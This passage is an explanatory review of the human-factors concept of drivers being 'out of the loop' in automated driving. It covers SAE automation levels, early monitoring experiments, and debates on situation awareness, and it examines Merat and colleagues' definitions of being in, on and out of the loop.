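# The out-of-the-loop concept in automated driving: definition, scope and measurement

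## Where the phrase came from and why it needed a definition

"Out of the loop" is a term from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It describes a person who has lost their grasp of a process that automation is running, and who may therefore cope badly when the automation fails or returns control to them. Researchers first studied pilots and plant operators, then applied the term to drivers as cars began to steer and brake automatically.

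When a car is steering itself along a motorway and keeping its distance from the lorry ahead, the driver may sit with her hands in her lap and read a message on her phone. Most people would agree that she is out of the loop, though they might give different reasons: she is not steering, she is not looking at the road, or, if the message brings bad news, her mind may stay on it after she looks up. If she puts the phone away and watches the traffic with her hands still in her lap, some researchers would continue to call her out of the loop and others would not.

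### The loop, and the driver's place in it

The word "loop" probably comes from control engineering, according to Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. In a control loop, a controller senses the state of something, compares it with a goal, acts to reduce the difference, and senses again to check the result. A driver keeping a car in its lane does this continually. She sees the car drift towards the line, turns the wheel a little, sees and feels the car come back, and eases off. Engineers call this loop closed because the result of each action feeds into the next. The loop would be open if she shut her eyes and held the wheel still.

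When a lane-keeping feature takes over the steering, the loop stays closed, but it now runs through a camera, a computer and a motor on the steering column. In the strict engineering sense, the driver is then out of the loop however closely she watches, because nothing she sees changes the car's path unless she steps in. Psychologists also use "control" to mean the effortful direction of attention that people need for new or difficult tasks but can do without in practised ones. Merat and colleagues point out that nobody had reconciled the two meanings for situations in which a human and a machine control something together.

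How much the driver still has to do depends on the automation. The usual scale for this is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering society SAE International. Its six levels describe the role that a feature's design assigns to the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. In *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, a presentation for a consortium of six carmakers, Tellis sorts features into these levels by asking who steers and controls the speed, who supervises, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

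| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | No sustained automation to take over from |
| 1 | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, within set conditions | System | Driver, when asked |
| 4 | System, within set conditions | System | System |
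| 5 | System, without such limits | System | System |

The most important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the driver has to supervise, which means watching both the road and the feature, noticing what the feature has missed, and stepping in without waiting for a signal. At Level 3 she may stop watching, but she must remain receptive, which means being able to notice and respond to a takeover request (the system's signal that she must resume driving) or an evident failure of the vehicle. According to Merat and colleagues, she must at least be awake and able to see, hear or feel the alert. The driver with the phone is failing to supervise, though she may be fully receptive.

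### From air traffic control to the laboratory

Merat and colleagues trace one of the earliest uses of the phrase to a patent that Goodyear Aerospace filed in 1969, when midair collisions had almost doubled in two years. The patent, *Method and Apparatus for Vehicle Traffic Control* (Meilander, 1972), describes a computer on the ground that would track all the aircraft in an area at once, predict which were on course to collide, and test manoeuvres until it found a safe one. Normally the computer would show this manoeuvre to an air traffic controller, who would pass it on to the aircraft. But "the controller could be left out of the loop", Meilander wrote, and the computer could direct the aircraft itself. The phrase therefore refers to the controller on the ground rather than the pilot. In that sentence, Meilander presents leaving the controller out as a design option and does not suggest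 that it might cause trouble.

Young reported in 1969 that people who watched a control task took two to five times as long to detect a change in the system as people who controlled it. Ephrath found the reverse in a simulated landing in 1975. His subjects missed fewer failures, and noticed them sooner, on the axis that an autopilot was flying. He attributed this largely to the extra work of flying by hand.

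Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tried to settle the disagreement with an experiment, which they published as a journal article in 1979. They tested five student pilots on a task that involved following a moving target on a small screen with a cursor. In manual trials the students moved the cursor with a hand control. In autopilot trials they watched a simulated controller do the tracking, with its error matched to each student's own. At random moments the computer changed the cursor's response so that a push on the control mostly set its acceleration instead of its speed. This kind of change makes a system much harder to steer. The students had to pull a trigger as soon as they noticed the failure. If they didn't respond within six seconds, the system returned to normal and the failure counted as missed. Each student faced 30 failures in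 each condition, and in some conditions also had to steady a second, unstable cursor with the other hand.

The students detected the failures considerably faster when they were steering than when they were watching. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate when steering, on a measure that also takes false alarms into account. But with no second task, the students caught on average about 48 per cent of the failures when steering and 69 per cent when watching, so the advantage of manual control in this experiment was speed. The second cursor made detection worse in both modes, but the students were still faster when steering.

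Wickens and Kessel thought the most likely explanation was that people who are steering can feel a failure as well as see it. They adapt to the changed system within a second or two and feel their own movements change as they do so, while people who are only watching have to rely on sight. The recordings fit this account, since the students' hand movements sped up after a failure and before they pulled the trigger. It would also explain Ephrath's result, because his failures were gradual sideways deviations that required no new way of steering, so people would have felt little change in their movements. If this is right, what people lose by letting go of the controls depends on the kind of failure they have to notice.

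The study had only five subjects, and all of them had practised both modes, so they could use what they had learned from controlling when they were monitoring. Wickens and Kessel suspected that the gap would widen if different people did each job. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, reported such a comparison with eighteen subjects, and this time those who controlled the system were both faster and more accurate. People who had first learned to control the system later became better monitors, but practice at monitoring did not improve control. The series, which also includes a 1981 chapter, supports the conclusion of Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, that active controllers detect failures better than passive monitors when other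 things are roughly equal.

However, the monitors in these experiments were told to watch a screen for failures, and they were not reading or daydreaming. They were out of the loop only in the sense that they did no manual tracking.

### From an arrangement to a problem

Merat and colleagues credit two papers from the 1990s with turning the phrase into a formal concept. In the first, published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had an expert system (a program that gives advice from stored rules) help people with a navigation task, then made it fail. People who had relied on more automation took longer to decide what to do and had lower situation awareness, meaning they perceived and understood less of what was happening and were less able to project what would come next. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively taking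 in the system's solution.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, wrote for engineers who run chemical plants and similar processes. They start from the design of the system. When designers give functions to a computer, they take the operator out of a control loop; the operator then interacts less with the system "and, consequently, operator awareness of system states may be reduced". Kaber and Endsley count three kinds of operator as out of the loop: supervisors, who oversee a computer and can redirect it; monitors, who wait for a critical event; and passive information processors, who follow the actions of another controller and accept or reject them. They list four consequences:

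- operators fail to notice changes and to intervene, especially after long periods of watching;
- they trust the computer too much;
- they lose awareness of the system's state;
- their manual skills decay.

In one of their examples, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The crew had not noticed the engine trouble, and they recovered the aircraft only after it had fallen thousands of feet towards the Pacific.

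The same paper contains an experiment that supports part of this account and conflicts with another part. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, under ten levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. In some trials the automation failed three times, each time leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what was happening. The students recovered from failures better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves, one box at a time, than if they had been queuing up boxes for the computer to process, which is consistent with the idea that staying active helps. Endsley and Kaber (1999) later reported the experiment in full in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* and drew the same conclusion about recovery.

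But students understood priorities and how far the tasks had progressed better at four of the most automated levels, including full automation, than under manual control. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students not having to choose what to do at those levels, which left them more time to look. A person can therefore be out of the control loop and understand the situation better for it, at least on a ten-minute task with nothing else to do, so the "may" in "may be reduced" is necessary.

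### One phrase, several kinds of driver

When road researchers adopted the phrase "out of the loop", it already referred to an arrangement (the computer has the controls), a state of mind (the person has lost track) and a drop in performance (the person reacts late or wrongly). Researchers did not all use it in the same sense. Merat and colleagues sort the uses they found in the driving literature, which has at least three.

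Some authors use the phrase to mean that the driver no longer physically controls the car, having taken her hands off the wheel or her feet off the pedals to become a supervisor. This is closest to Kaber and Endsley's usage, and to what Wickens and Kessel had tested. Others reserve the phrase for drivers who have stopped monitoring the system and the traffic. Still others connect it with daydreaming or distraction, which can happen even when a driver is looking straight ahead. Some combine these meanings. Schwarz, in a paper on takeover requests, writes of the lack of situational awareness in a driver who "has dropped out of the control loop", as though leaving the control loop also meant losing awareness.

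The choice of definition changes which drivers count as out of the loop. For example, three drivers might use the same self-steering car. One watches the traffic with her hands in her lap, one reads a message, and one looks at the road while thinking about something else. If being out of the loop means not physically controlling the car, all three are out of the loop. If it means not monitoring, the reader is out of the loop and the watcher is not, while the answer for the third driver depends on whether monitoring means looking or understanding. Two research teams could therefore both report on the reactions of "out-of-the-loop drivers" after studying people in quite different conditions. Any difference between their results might come from the automation or only from how each team defined the term.

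Even within the "mental" reading, Merat and colleagues found it unclear whether authors who wrote about a loss of cognitive control were referring to effortful attention or to any thinking that driving requires beyond moving the wheel and pedals. The two meanings differ for an experienced driver on a familiar road, who does much of the job without effort.

The carmakers had the same difficulty with the word "loop". In his presentation, Tellis uses it in at least two senses. A Level 2 driver must stay in the loop of detecting and responding to objects and events on the road. A Level 3 driver may leave that loop but must stay in a second one, detecting and responding to alerts from the automation. A Level 3 driver who is reading is therefore out of the first loop but in the second.

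### An earlier definition and the working group

A group on intelligent transport systems that supported the United Nations forum for harmonising vehicle regulations had attempted an official definition, which Merat and colleagues cite from a 2009 paper by Kienle and others. Under this definition, drivers are out of the loop if they lack immediate awareness of their own car and the traffic around it, and the reason is that they are not "actively monitoring, making decisions or providing input" as drivers.

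Merat and colleagues object that the definition's four main terms, "aware", "monitoring", "decisions" and "input", are undefined. Each could refer to the physical side of driving, the mental side or both. They add that the definition does not address the different levels of the driving task, from holding a lane to choosing a route, or the likely consequences of being out of the loop.

The wording is also ambiguous, because it does not specify whether a driver must have stopped doing all three things to be out of the loop, or just one of them. The driver who reads her message satisfies every clause. A driver who steers by hand while her mind is elsewhere is unaware of the traffic but is still providing input. She is in the loop if a driver has to have stopped doing all three, but may be out of it if stopping any one is enough. On that second reading, however, a driver who watches attentively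 with her hands in her lap also meets the condition about input, and whether she is out of the loop depends on how much awareness counts as "immediate".

The problem was next taken up by members of the Trilateral Human Factors Working Group, which exists under an agreement between Europe, North America and Japan to share research on the human side of vehicle automation. The resulting paper has sixteen authors, an unusually broad group for work on terminology. They include academics from Leeds, MIT, Virginia Tech, Iowa and Tsukuba, and researchers from the German aerospace centre DLR and the Japanese institute AIST. Others came from General Motors, Nissan, Honda, BMW, Volvo Cars, Volvo's truck business and the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A definition that this group could accept had some chance of being used by the people who build and regulate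 the systems, as well as by those who run the experiments.

In a series of meetings, in person and online, the group discussed three questions it had set itself: how to define being in the loop precisely, how to measure it, and what the likely implications are of being out of it.

It had trouble with the first. Merat and colleagues report that even these specialists had "fundamental differences" over what the loop was. This is less surprising given that General Motors and Nissan also belonged to the consortium for which Tellis described two loops. The members could not say whether a given driver was in the loop until they agreed on what it was.

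They did agree on two precautions. The first was to distinguish the situations that put a driver out of the loop from the effects on her driving. Otherwise, the claim that out-of-the-loop drivers react slowly could become circular, because slow reactions would be part of the definition. The second was to consider what the manufacturer intends the system for and whether the manufacturer expects the driver to supervise. The group then based its definition on the tasks a driver performs while the automation is on, using two criteria: whether she is physically controlling the vehicle and whether she is monitoring the driving situation.

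## The two parts of the driver's job: physical control and monitoring

Physical control and monitoring are easy to separate in theory, but the driver of an ordinary car does both at once, with the same eyes and hands, and rarely notices where one ends and the other begins. Looking first at how the two fit together in manual driving makes it easier to see what automation changes.

### Three loops, one inside another

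Merat and colleagues divide driving into three levels, taken from a 1985 paper by the psychologist John Michon. Each level is a control loop, and the loops differ mainly in how fast they run. At the operational level, the driver steers, brakes and accelerates to hold her speed and lane position, making corrections over milliseconds to seconds. At the tactical level, she responds to objects and events and carries out manoeuvres such as changing lanes or crossing a junction, over seconds to minutes. At the strategic level, she chooses a destination and navigates to it, over minutes to hours. Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, starts from the same levels and describes driving as a constantly changing set of basic tasks that the driver must combine and switch between.

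Suppose a driver is on a motorway behind a lorry doing 90 km/h and would like to do 110. If she pulls out 40 metres behind the lorry and moves back in 40 metres ahead of it, she has to gain about 100 metres on it, counting the length of both vehicles. At a difference of 20 km/h this takes 18 seconds, during which her car covers about 550 metres. She has room to overtake if her exit is two kilometres away, but should stay behind the lorry if it is 500 metres away. Deciding whether to overtake is the strategic part of the task. The tactical part is checking the mirrors, letting a faster car go by, choosing a gap and deciding when to move back in. The operational part is pressing the accelerator, turning the wheel slightly and making the many small corrections that keep her between the lines as she passes.

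The levels also depend on each other in the opposite direction. If she accelerates too gently, the gap closes and she has to brake and drop back behind the lorry. If she tries again too late, she may still be alongside it when she reaches the exit, and then she needs a new route.

Because of this dependence, Merat and colleagues do not tie the driver's use of the wheel and pedals to a single loop. The same turn of the wheel can correct a drift or start a lane change. Their term "physical control" therefore covers both the operational and tactical levels, from holding a lane position to changing lanes. It does not cover the choice of route, which a passenger could make. They also treat the time scales as a rough guide. A driver responds to events almost continuously in stop-and-go traffic or on a winding mountain road, but may have nothing to respond to for minutes on a straight, empty country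 road.

Automation separates levels of the driving task that the driver handles together in a manual car. With a feature that keeps the car in its lane and maintains the distance to the vehicle ahead, the driver may still decide when to overtake, but the feature determines how quickly the car accelerates. If it accelerates more slowly than she would have, the gap she judged long enough may be too short. She can allow for this only if she knows how the feature behaves, which she would not have had to learn in a manual car.

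### Steering by eye and by feel

Holding a lane seems to take no thought, but it requires a steady supply of information. Drivers look repeatedly at the road close to the car and at the road further off. Salvucci and Gray (2004), in *A two-point visual control model of steering*, turned this habit into a model. The driver in their model uses a near point to stay in the middle of the lane and a far point to prepare for what the road does next. She does not have to work out the curvature of the bend. All she needs is the direction in which she sees each point, that is, its angle from straight ahead. In simplified form the rule is:

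rate of turning the wheel = *a* × (rate at which the far point shifts) + *b* × (rate at which the near point shifts) + *c* × (angle of the near point)

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* set how strongly the driver reacts to each quantity. On a straight road, with the car in the middle of its lane, both points stay still, the near point is straight ahead, and she does not turn the wheel. When a bend approaches, the far point moves to one side, so she starts to turn before the car has left the middle of the lane. If a gust of wind pushes the car off center, the near point moves to one side and, because of the last term, she keeps correcting until the point is central again. In thick fog she would not see the far point and would have to rely on the near one, so her corrections would come late.

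Neumann and Deml (2011), in *The Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering*, tested the assumption that two regions are enough for steering, with 42 people in a driving simulator. They put the near region about 8 metres in front of the car and the far region 0.9 seconds down the road. At 100 km/h, the far region is 25 metres ahead, and the car reaches the near region in less than a third of a second. These distances are suited to keeping the car on its path but are far too short for dealing with a queue of traffic beyond the next bend. For that, the driver has to look further ahead, to the sides and in the mirrors.

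The driver also steers by feel. The wheel resists her hands, the seat presses against her in a bend, and the engine note rises when she accelerates. After each movement, she senses whether the car has responded as she expected, and this guides her next movement. Researchers call this close connection between sensing and acting perceptual-motor coupling. Physical control, as Merat and colleagues describe it, requires this direct link between what the driver perceives and what she does with the wheel and pedals. They say the cycle of sensing and acting also produces her moment-to-moment predictions of how the traffic and the road will change.

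When a machine steers, the driver loses part of this information. If the road turns icy, a driver with her hands on the wheel may feel the steering go light before she sees anything wrong, while one with her hands in her lap has to notice the ice some other way. Wickens and Kessel suspected the same disadvantage in their monitors, who could rely only on sight.

A second loss has more to do with the habit of checking the road than with sensation. When a driver is steering manually and looks at her phone for too long, the car drifts towards the line, and the drift, or the fright it gives her, makes her look back at the road. How often she has to look depends largely on how quickly the scene changes, so she looks more often at higher speeds, in dense traffic and on bends, and having to steer partly enforces this. Once the car steers itself, she can look away for half a minute with no immediate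 consequence, and she can no longer tell from the car's movement that she has looked away for too long.

### What the driver has to understand

Monitoring involves more than looking at the road. Merat and colleagues describe it in terms of situation awareness, using the three stages that Endsley set out in 1995: perception, comprehension and projection.

A driver in the outside lane of a two-lane motorway perceives the situation when she sees brake lights some way ahead in the inside lane and a van in that lane coming up behind a slow lorry. She comprehends it when she realises that the inside lane is backing up and the van is about to run out of room. She projects how it will develop when she expects the van to pull out in front of her within the next few seconds. Another driver might see the same brake lights and the same van, yet be surprised when the van pulls out. A camera pointed at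 her face would still have recorded her as attentive, because she was looking in the right place.

For this reason, Merat and colleagues say that to monitor adequately, a driver must both attend to driving and understand how the situation will develop. They apply this requirement at every level of driving, since a driver can fail to foresee a drift out of the lane, a van pulling out, or a missed exit.

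Automation requires the driver to predict what her own car will do, as well as what the traffic will do, because she no longer controls all of the car's actions herself. Suppose the car is steering itself and the lane markings disappear at roadworks just before a bend. She has to notice that the markings have gone, or that a dashboard symbol has changed colour, know that the steering feature relies on the markings, and expect that the car may run straight on where the road turns. If she believes that the feature steers by satellite map, she will get the last step wrong even if she has read the road perfectly. Merat and colleagues therefore include the automation's actions and current state in the "driving situation" that the driver has to monitor.

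They also describe awareness as part of a cycle, drawing on work by Ma and Kaber. The driver's understanding affects her decisions, her actions change the situation, and she perceives the result and updates her understanding. When she only supervises, the car's actions change the situation, and she sees the results of decisions she did not make. She can still learn from them, but she has to work out why the car slowed down, which she would already know if she had braked herself.

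### Attention, with and without effort

According to the working group, a driver does not have to concentrate all the time to monitor, even if monitoring means understanding. Its reasons depend on what it means by attention.

The group based its account of attention on a framework that Engström and others produced in 2013 for an earlier US–European working group. Engström and his co-authors define attention as the allocation of resources to activities, which is broader than the common idea of a spotlight that picks out what people perceive. The resources include the eyes and ears, the hands and feet, the brain mechanisms that interpret what a person senses and control her movements, and the limited capacity for deliberate thought. A driver reading a message has allocated her eyes, perhaps one hand, and most of her deliberate thought to the phone. A driver who looks at the road while worrying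 about her job has allocated her eyes to driving but her deliberate thought to the worry.

Inattention, on this account, is a mismatch between how the driver allocates resources and what the activities critical for safe driving require. Whether a behaviour counts as inattentive therefore depends on the situation. Looking at the navigation screen for two seconds may be harmless on an empty road but far too long in a queue. The drawback is that someone has to decide which activities were critical at a given moment, which is much easier after a crash than before one.

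Not all of these resources require effort. The counterpart of effortful control is automatic performance, which happens mostly outside awareness. According to an account that goes back to Schneider and Shiffrin (1977), people develop it by responding to the same signal in the same way many times. A learner thinks about the clutch, but after a year of driving she no longer does. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) presents driving, like typing or playing an instrument, as a combination of the two, with limited attention working alongside automatic routines. People with such skills often cannot explain how they perform so well, and they tend to perform worse when they think about it.

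Merat and colleagues do not require conscious effort for a driver to be in the loop, because an experienced commuter can drive well without it. A driver needs deliberate control in a new or uncertain situation, but on a familiar road she may steer and monitor more or less automatically. They treat the difference as a matter of degree, since the amount of effort changes from moment to moment with the driver's practice and with what is happening around her.

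The argument is convincing for a driver who is steering, but it less clearly applies to one who is supervising. Steering becomes automatic because the driver practises it thousands of times on every trip, and the same kind of error always needs the same kind of correction. A supervisor may go weeks without correcting anything, and when she does, it may be for a reason she has not met before, so she gets little of the consistent practice that makes a skill automatic. She may still find it easy to watch the traffic, because she learned to do that as an ordinary driver, but watching for when the car is about to make a mistake may keep taking effort.

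Monitoring is also hard to observe in practice. An experienced driver who monitors automatically and a driver who is daydreaming can look exactly alike, with their eyes on the road and their faces relaxed. They differ in whether they understand what is about to happen, which nobody can observe directly.

### Is situation awareness something a driver can lose?

This matters more because human factors researchers don't agree on what situation awareness is. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, introduced a debate about it in *Cognition, Technology & Work*, the journal that published the working group's definition three years later. They asked whether situation awareness is a process or the product of one, whether it can be measured reliably, and how it relates to the "somewhat similar" idea of being out of the loop.

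Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and Erik Hollnagel had already criticized the concept of situation awareness in 2004. They called it a "folk model", a commonsense label that sounds like an explanation but does not explain how a failure came about. The reasoning can easily become circular. For example, an investigator may conclude that a driver lost situation awareness, with her late braking as the only evidence, and then use that loss to explain why she braked late.

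In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) added the objection that after an accident, anyone can find something in the surroundings that the person involved had not taken in. Saying that she lost situation awareness, he writes, just states "the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now". According to Dekker, 85 per cent of the reports that Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to such a loss. He also describes a criminal case in which the prosecution treated situation awareness, a term researchers had introduced to describe a state of mind, as a duty that a person could be punished for failing. It argued that an operator had been negligent because he had "lost situation awareness" in an accident that killed two people.

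Endsley rejected this. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, she replied to Dekker that situation awareness is a valid and distinct concept, has a theory behind it, and helps designers find what is wrong with a system. She denied that using the concept means blaming the operator. Endsley (2015) argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that the wider criticism of her model rests on misreadings. For example, some critics found the model static, and she replied that it contains a feedback loop in which people gather information and act on their surroundings.

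Endsley's point about design is fair. If a driver does not know that the steering feature has switched itself off, the concept gives an engineer a reason to ask whether the dashboard symbol was too small. But Dekker's complaint is largely about how investigators and courts use the term, and Endsley's intentions don't answer that complaint. The two positions are also more compatible than their tone suggests, since Dekker too wants researchers to look for the causes of poor performance in the equipment.

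Salmon, Walker and Stanton, who accept much of Dekker's argument, want to keep the concept but attribute awareness to the whole system of people and equipment instead of the individual. A car whose camera is tracking a lorry would then contribute to the system's awareness even if the driver had not noticed the lorry. Endsley objects that it would then be enough for the information to be somewhere in the system. This objection is hard to answer in the case of a supervising driver, because she has to step in when the camera has missed something or the software has misread it, and only her own understanding can help her then.

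So the working group had good reason to include the driver's understanding in its definition, but doing so introduced the circularity problem. The group wanted to separate being out of the loop from its effects on driving. Yet for measurement, Merat and colleagues suggest that researchers can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they would in manual driving. Dekker and Hollnagel criticised this inference.

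Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring what a driver understands before anything goes wrong, for instance by pausing a simulator to ask her questions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, found more evidence for the validity of such questions than for any other kind of measure. When awareness is measured separately from performance, the two are not very closely related. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. A later analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate.

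Neither analysis is specific to drivers. A weak correlation does not make the definition wrong, since a driver may understand nothing of the surrounding traffic and avoid a crash by luck, or understand all of it and brake too late. But it does mean that showing drivers were unaware of something does not show that they would have failed to cope with it.

Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote Sarter and Woods, who thought it futile to look for the most important contents of situation awareness because the significance of any piece of information depends on its context. A driver approaching a lane closure may know that her lane ends in 500 metres but not that a motorcycle is coming up beside her. A research team has to decide whether she should be aware of the motorcycle before it can say whether she is monitoring.

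## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop

Merat and colleagues use physical control and monitoring to define three states. A driver is in the loop when she is "in physical control of the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation". She is on the loop when she is "not in physical control of the vehicle, but monitoring the driving situation". She is out of the loop when she is doing neither, or when she is "in physical control of the vehicle but not monitoring the driving situation".

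| | Monitoring the driving situation | Not monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| In physical control | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Not in physical control | On the loop | Out of the loop |

A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop whether or not she has physical control, as both entries in the right-hand column show. Physical control only determines whether a driver who is monitoring is in the loop or on it. A driver can therefore be out of the loop in a car with no automation, for example if she is steering while typing a message that stops her from monitoring the traffic. The scheme also departs from older usage. Wickens and Kessel's monitors, who watched a screen for failures, would be on the loop. So would the supervisors whom Kaber and Endsley counted as out of the loop, provided they were paying attention.

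Physical control may matter even if monitoring alone decides who is out of the loop. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated town, sometimes by hand and sometimes with a Level 2 system that steered and held the speed while their hands were off the wheel. The researchers told them that the system could not detect hazards, so they had to watch the road throughout and take over to avoid a collision. When driving by hand, most people reacted before a potential hazard, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, became an actual one, but with the automation on they tended to react afterwards. The participants may not always have monitored the road as instructed, but the result gives some support to treating an attentive driver who is not controlling the car as a separate case.

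### One drive, six stretches

Suppose a driver's car has two automated features. The Level 2 feature steers and controls the speed on motorways, and she can take her hands off the wheel as long as she watches the road. The Level 3 feature does all the driving in slow motorway queues and alerts her to take over when the queue clears.

| Where she is | What she is doing | Physical control | Monitoring | State |
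|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Steering, and watching a cyclist who is about to pass a parked van | Yes | Yes | In the loop |
| Main road | Steering with one hand and typing a message, unaware that the cars ahead are slowing for a roundabout | Yes | No | Out of the loop |
| Motorway, Level 2 feature on | Hands in her lap, following the traffic and the dashboard | No | Yes | On the loop |
| Motorway, Level 2 feature on | Reading the reply on her phone | No | No | Out of the loop |
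| Motorway, Level 2 feature on | Looking at the road but thinking about the reply | No | Uncertain | On or out of the loop |
| Motorway queue, Level 3 feature on | Reading a novel | No | No | Out of the loop |

During the motorway stretches, she moves between being on the loop and out of it only because her attention changes. She presses no button, and the car keeps driving the same way at the same speed. A researcher could therefore tell from a record of when the automation was on that she was not in the loop, but not whether she was on it or out of it.

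The definition does not clearly classify the period in which she looks at the road while thinking about the reply. She can be on the loop without concentrating, so her wandering thoughts alone do not put her out of it. She is on the loop if she still understands what the traffic and the car are about to do, and out of it if something she is looking straight at would take her by surprise.

Where a driver looks is a poor guide to whether she is in, on or out of the loop. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, point out that people do not process everything they look at, a problem researchers call "looked but failed to see". Changes in how drivers move their eyes may be an indirect sign. According to *State 3*, the distraction part of a survey of driver monitoring, drivers occupied by a demanding secondary task make fewer rapid eye movements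 and check their mirrors and instruments less. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* refers to earlier work by the same team, in which a statistical model distinguished drivers who were supervising properly from those whose minds were wandering a great deal. That is encouraging for the extreme cases, but a driver who is half thinking about a message would be harder to classify.

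Reading the novel in the queue takes her out of the loop, as the phone did on the motorway. Merat and colleagues accept this, writing that a driver at Level 3 is "intentionally taken OOTL (by design)". The term describes what she is doing, not whether she should be doing something else. With the Level 2 feature she is neglecting her part of the job, while with the Level 3 feature she is using the car as its maker intended.

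### The trouble with "and/or"

Just before the three definitions, Merat and colleagues describe being out of the loop more loosely, as "the lack of physical vehicle control and/or a lack of situation monitoring". By this wording, lacking either one is enough. The driver who watches the motorway traffic with her hands in her lap would be out of the loop because she lacks physical control, although the three definitions place her on the loop.

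The looser wording would be correct if there were only two states. Being in the loop requires both control and monitoring, so a driver who lacked either would be out of the loop. But Merat and colleagues add a third state, for drivers who have given up control but still monitor, and the looser wording does not allow for it.

The formal definitions should take precedence. Otherwise every driver on the loop would also be out of it, and the middle state would have no purpose. The looser idea still appears in the paper's discussion of measurement, where Merat and colleagues include sensors that detect physical control among the measures of being out of the loop. Under their definition, such sensors can distinguish a driver in the loop from one on the loop, but cannot show that a driver is out of the loop.

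### Three categories or a matter of degree

Merat and colleagues also say that the states should be seen as "levels of engagement along a continuum" rather than as discrete. This need not contradict the definitions, because thresholds can divide a continuum into categories, as the legal age of adulthood does. But Merat and colleagues don't set thresholds, so two researchers could agree on everything a driver did and still disagree about whether she was in, on or out of the loop.

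Tyron Louw, who co-wrote the paper, treated being out of the loop as a matter of degree in his doctoral thesis. He designed experiments to take drivers "progressively further" out of the loop for short periods, partly by varying how much they engaged in another task. This makes sense in the laboratory, where the experimenter can rank the conditions from least to most absorbing without deciding where being out of the loop begins.

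A single continuum is awkward when drivers differ in both control and monitoring. Suppose one driver steers by hand but glances at her phone every few seconds, while another keeps her hands in her lap and watches the road almost all the time. The first driver has more control but monitors less. To say which of them is further out of the loop, a researcher would have to weigh control against monitoring, and the definition provides no way to do that. It is simpler to report each driver's position on two separate scales.

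*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how people write about humans overseeing machines, similarly distinguishes a control loop from an information loop. It concludes that Endsley and Kiris were writing mainly about information when they described poor out-of-the-loop performance. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping her informed, which gives her no power over what happens. The paper therefore argues that placing a human in, on or next to the loop "does little to communicate what is actually happening". This criticism is fair when the phrases are used without a definition, but it has less force against a definition that names two things to check, as long as the people who use the phrases do check them.

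### When the driver and the car share control

Physical control can also be partial. With adaptive cruise control alone, the driver steers while the car accelerates and brakes to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Merat and colleagues count both steering and speed as physical control, so the driver has only half of it. Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" describes her accurately, because the first implies that she also controls the speed and the second that she does not steer.

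A driver who steers while the car controls its speed is best described as in the loop for steering and on the loop for speed, provided she monitors both. Merat and colleagues come close to this view. They say that a car that steers itself but continuously feeds forces back through the wheel keeps the driver "in the lateral control loop, to some degree", where "lateral" refers to steering. If her hands only follow the wheel, though, she regains some of the feel that drivers lose to automation but does not adjust the steering in response to it.

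Treating steering and speed control separately matters most when the car returns only one of them to the driver. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, studied 40 people in a simulator with a Level 2 system that combined lane centring with adaptive cruise control. In such a car, a bend can be too sharp for the lane centring, and the system then returns the steering to the driver but keeps regulating the speed. The driver has to know which task is now hers. If she thinks everything is still automatic, she will not steer, and if she thinks everything has switched off, she may press the accelerator unnecessarily.

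Some designs also divide the steering. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a simulator study in which people overtook on a two-way road while the car handled the speed and part of the steering. In one of the two designs compared, full authority over the steering passed between driver and automation depending on whether the driver was applying force to the wheel. A driver using this system could go from being on the loop to being in the steering loop and back again during one overtaking manoeuvre, so a single label for the whole drive would give a reader very little information.

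Even when the car does all the steering, it may matter whether the driver is touching the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and others on silent failures, in which the automation fails without detecting the failure and gives no warning. Drivers reacted to these failures more quickly with a Level 2 system that required their hands on the wheel than with a hands-off one. If both groups were monitoring, both were on the loop, so the category leaves out a difference that affected how quickly they reacted.

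### Minimum required attention

The largest gap in the definition is that Merat and colleagues do not say how long a driver must look away before she has stopped monitoring and is out of the loop. The threshold lies somewhere between looking at her phone for half a second, which does not count, and reading for a minute, which does.

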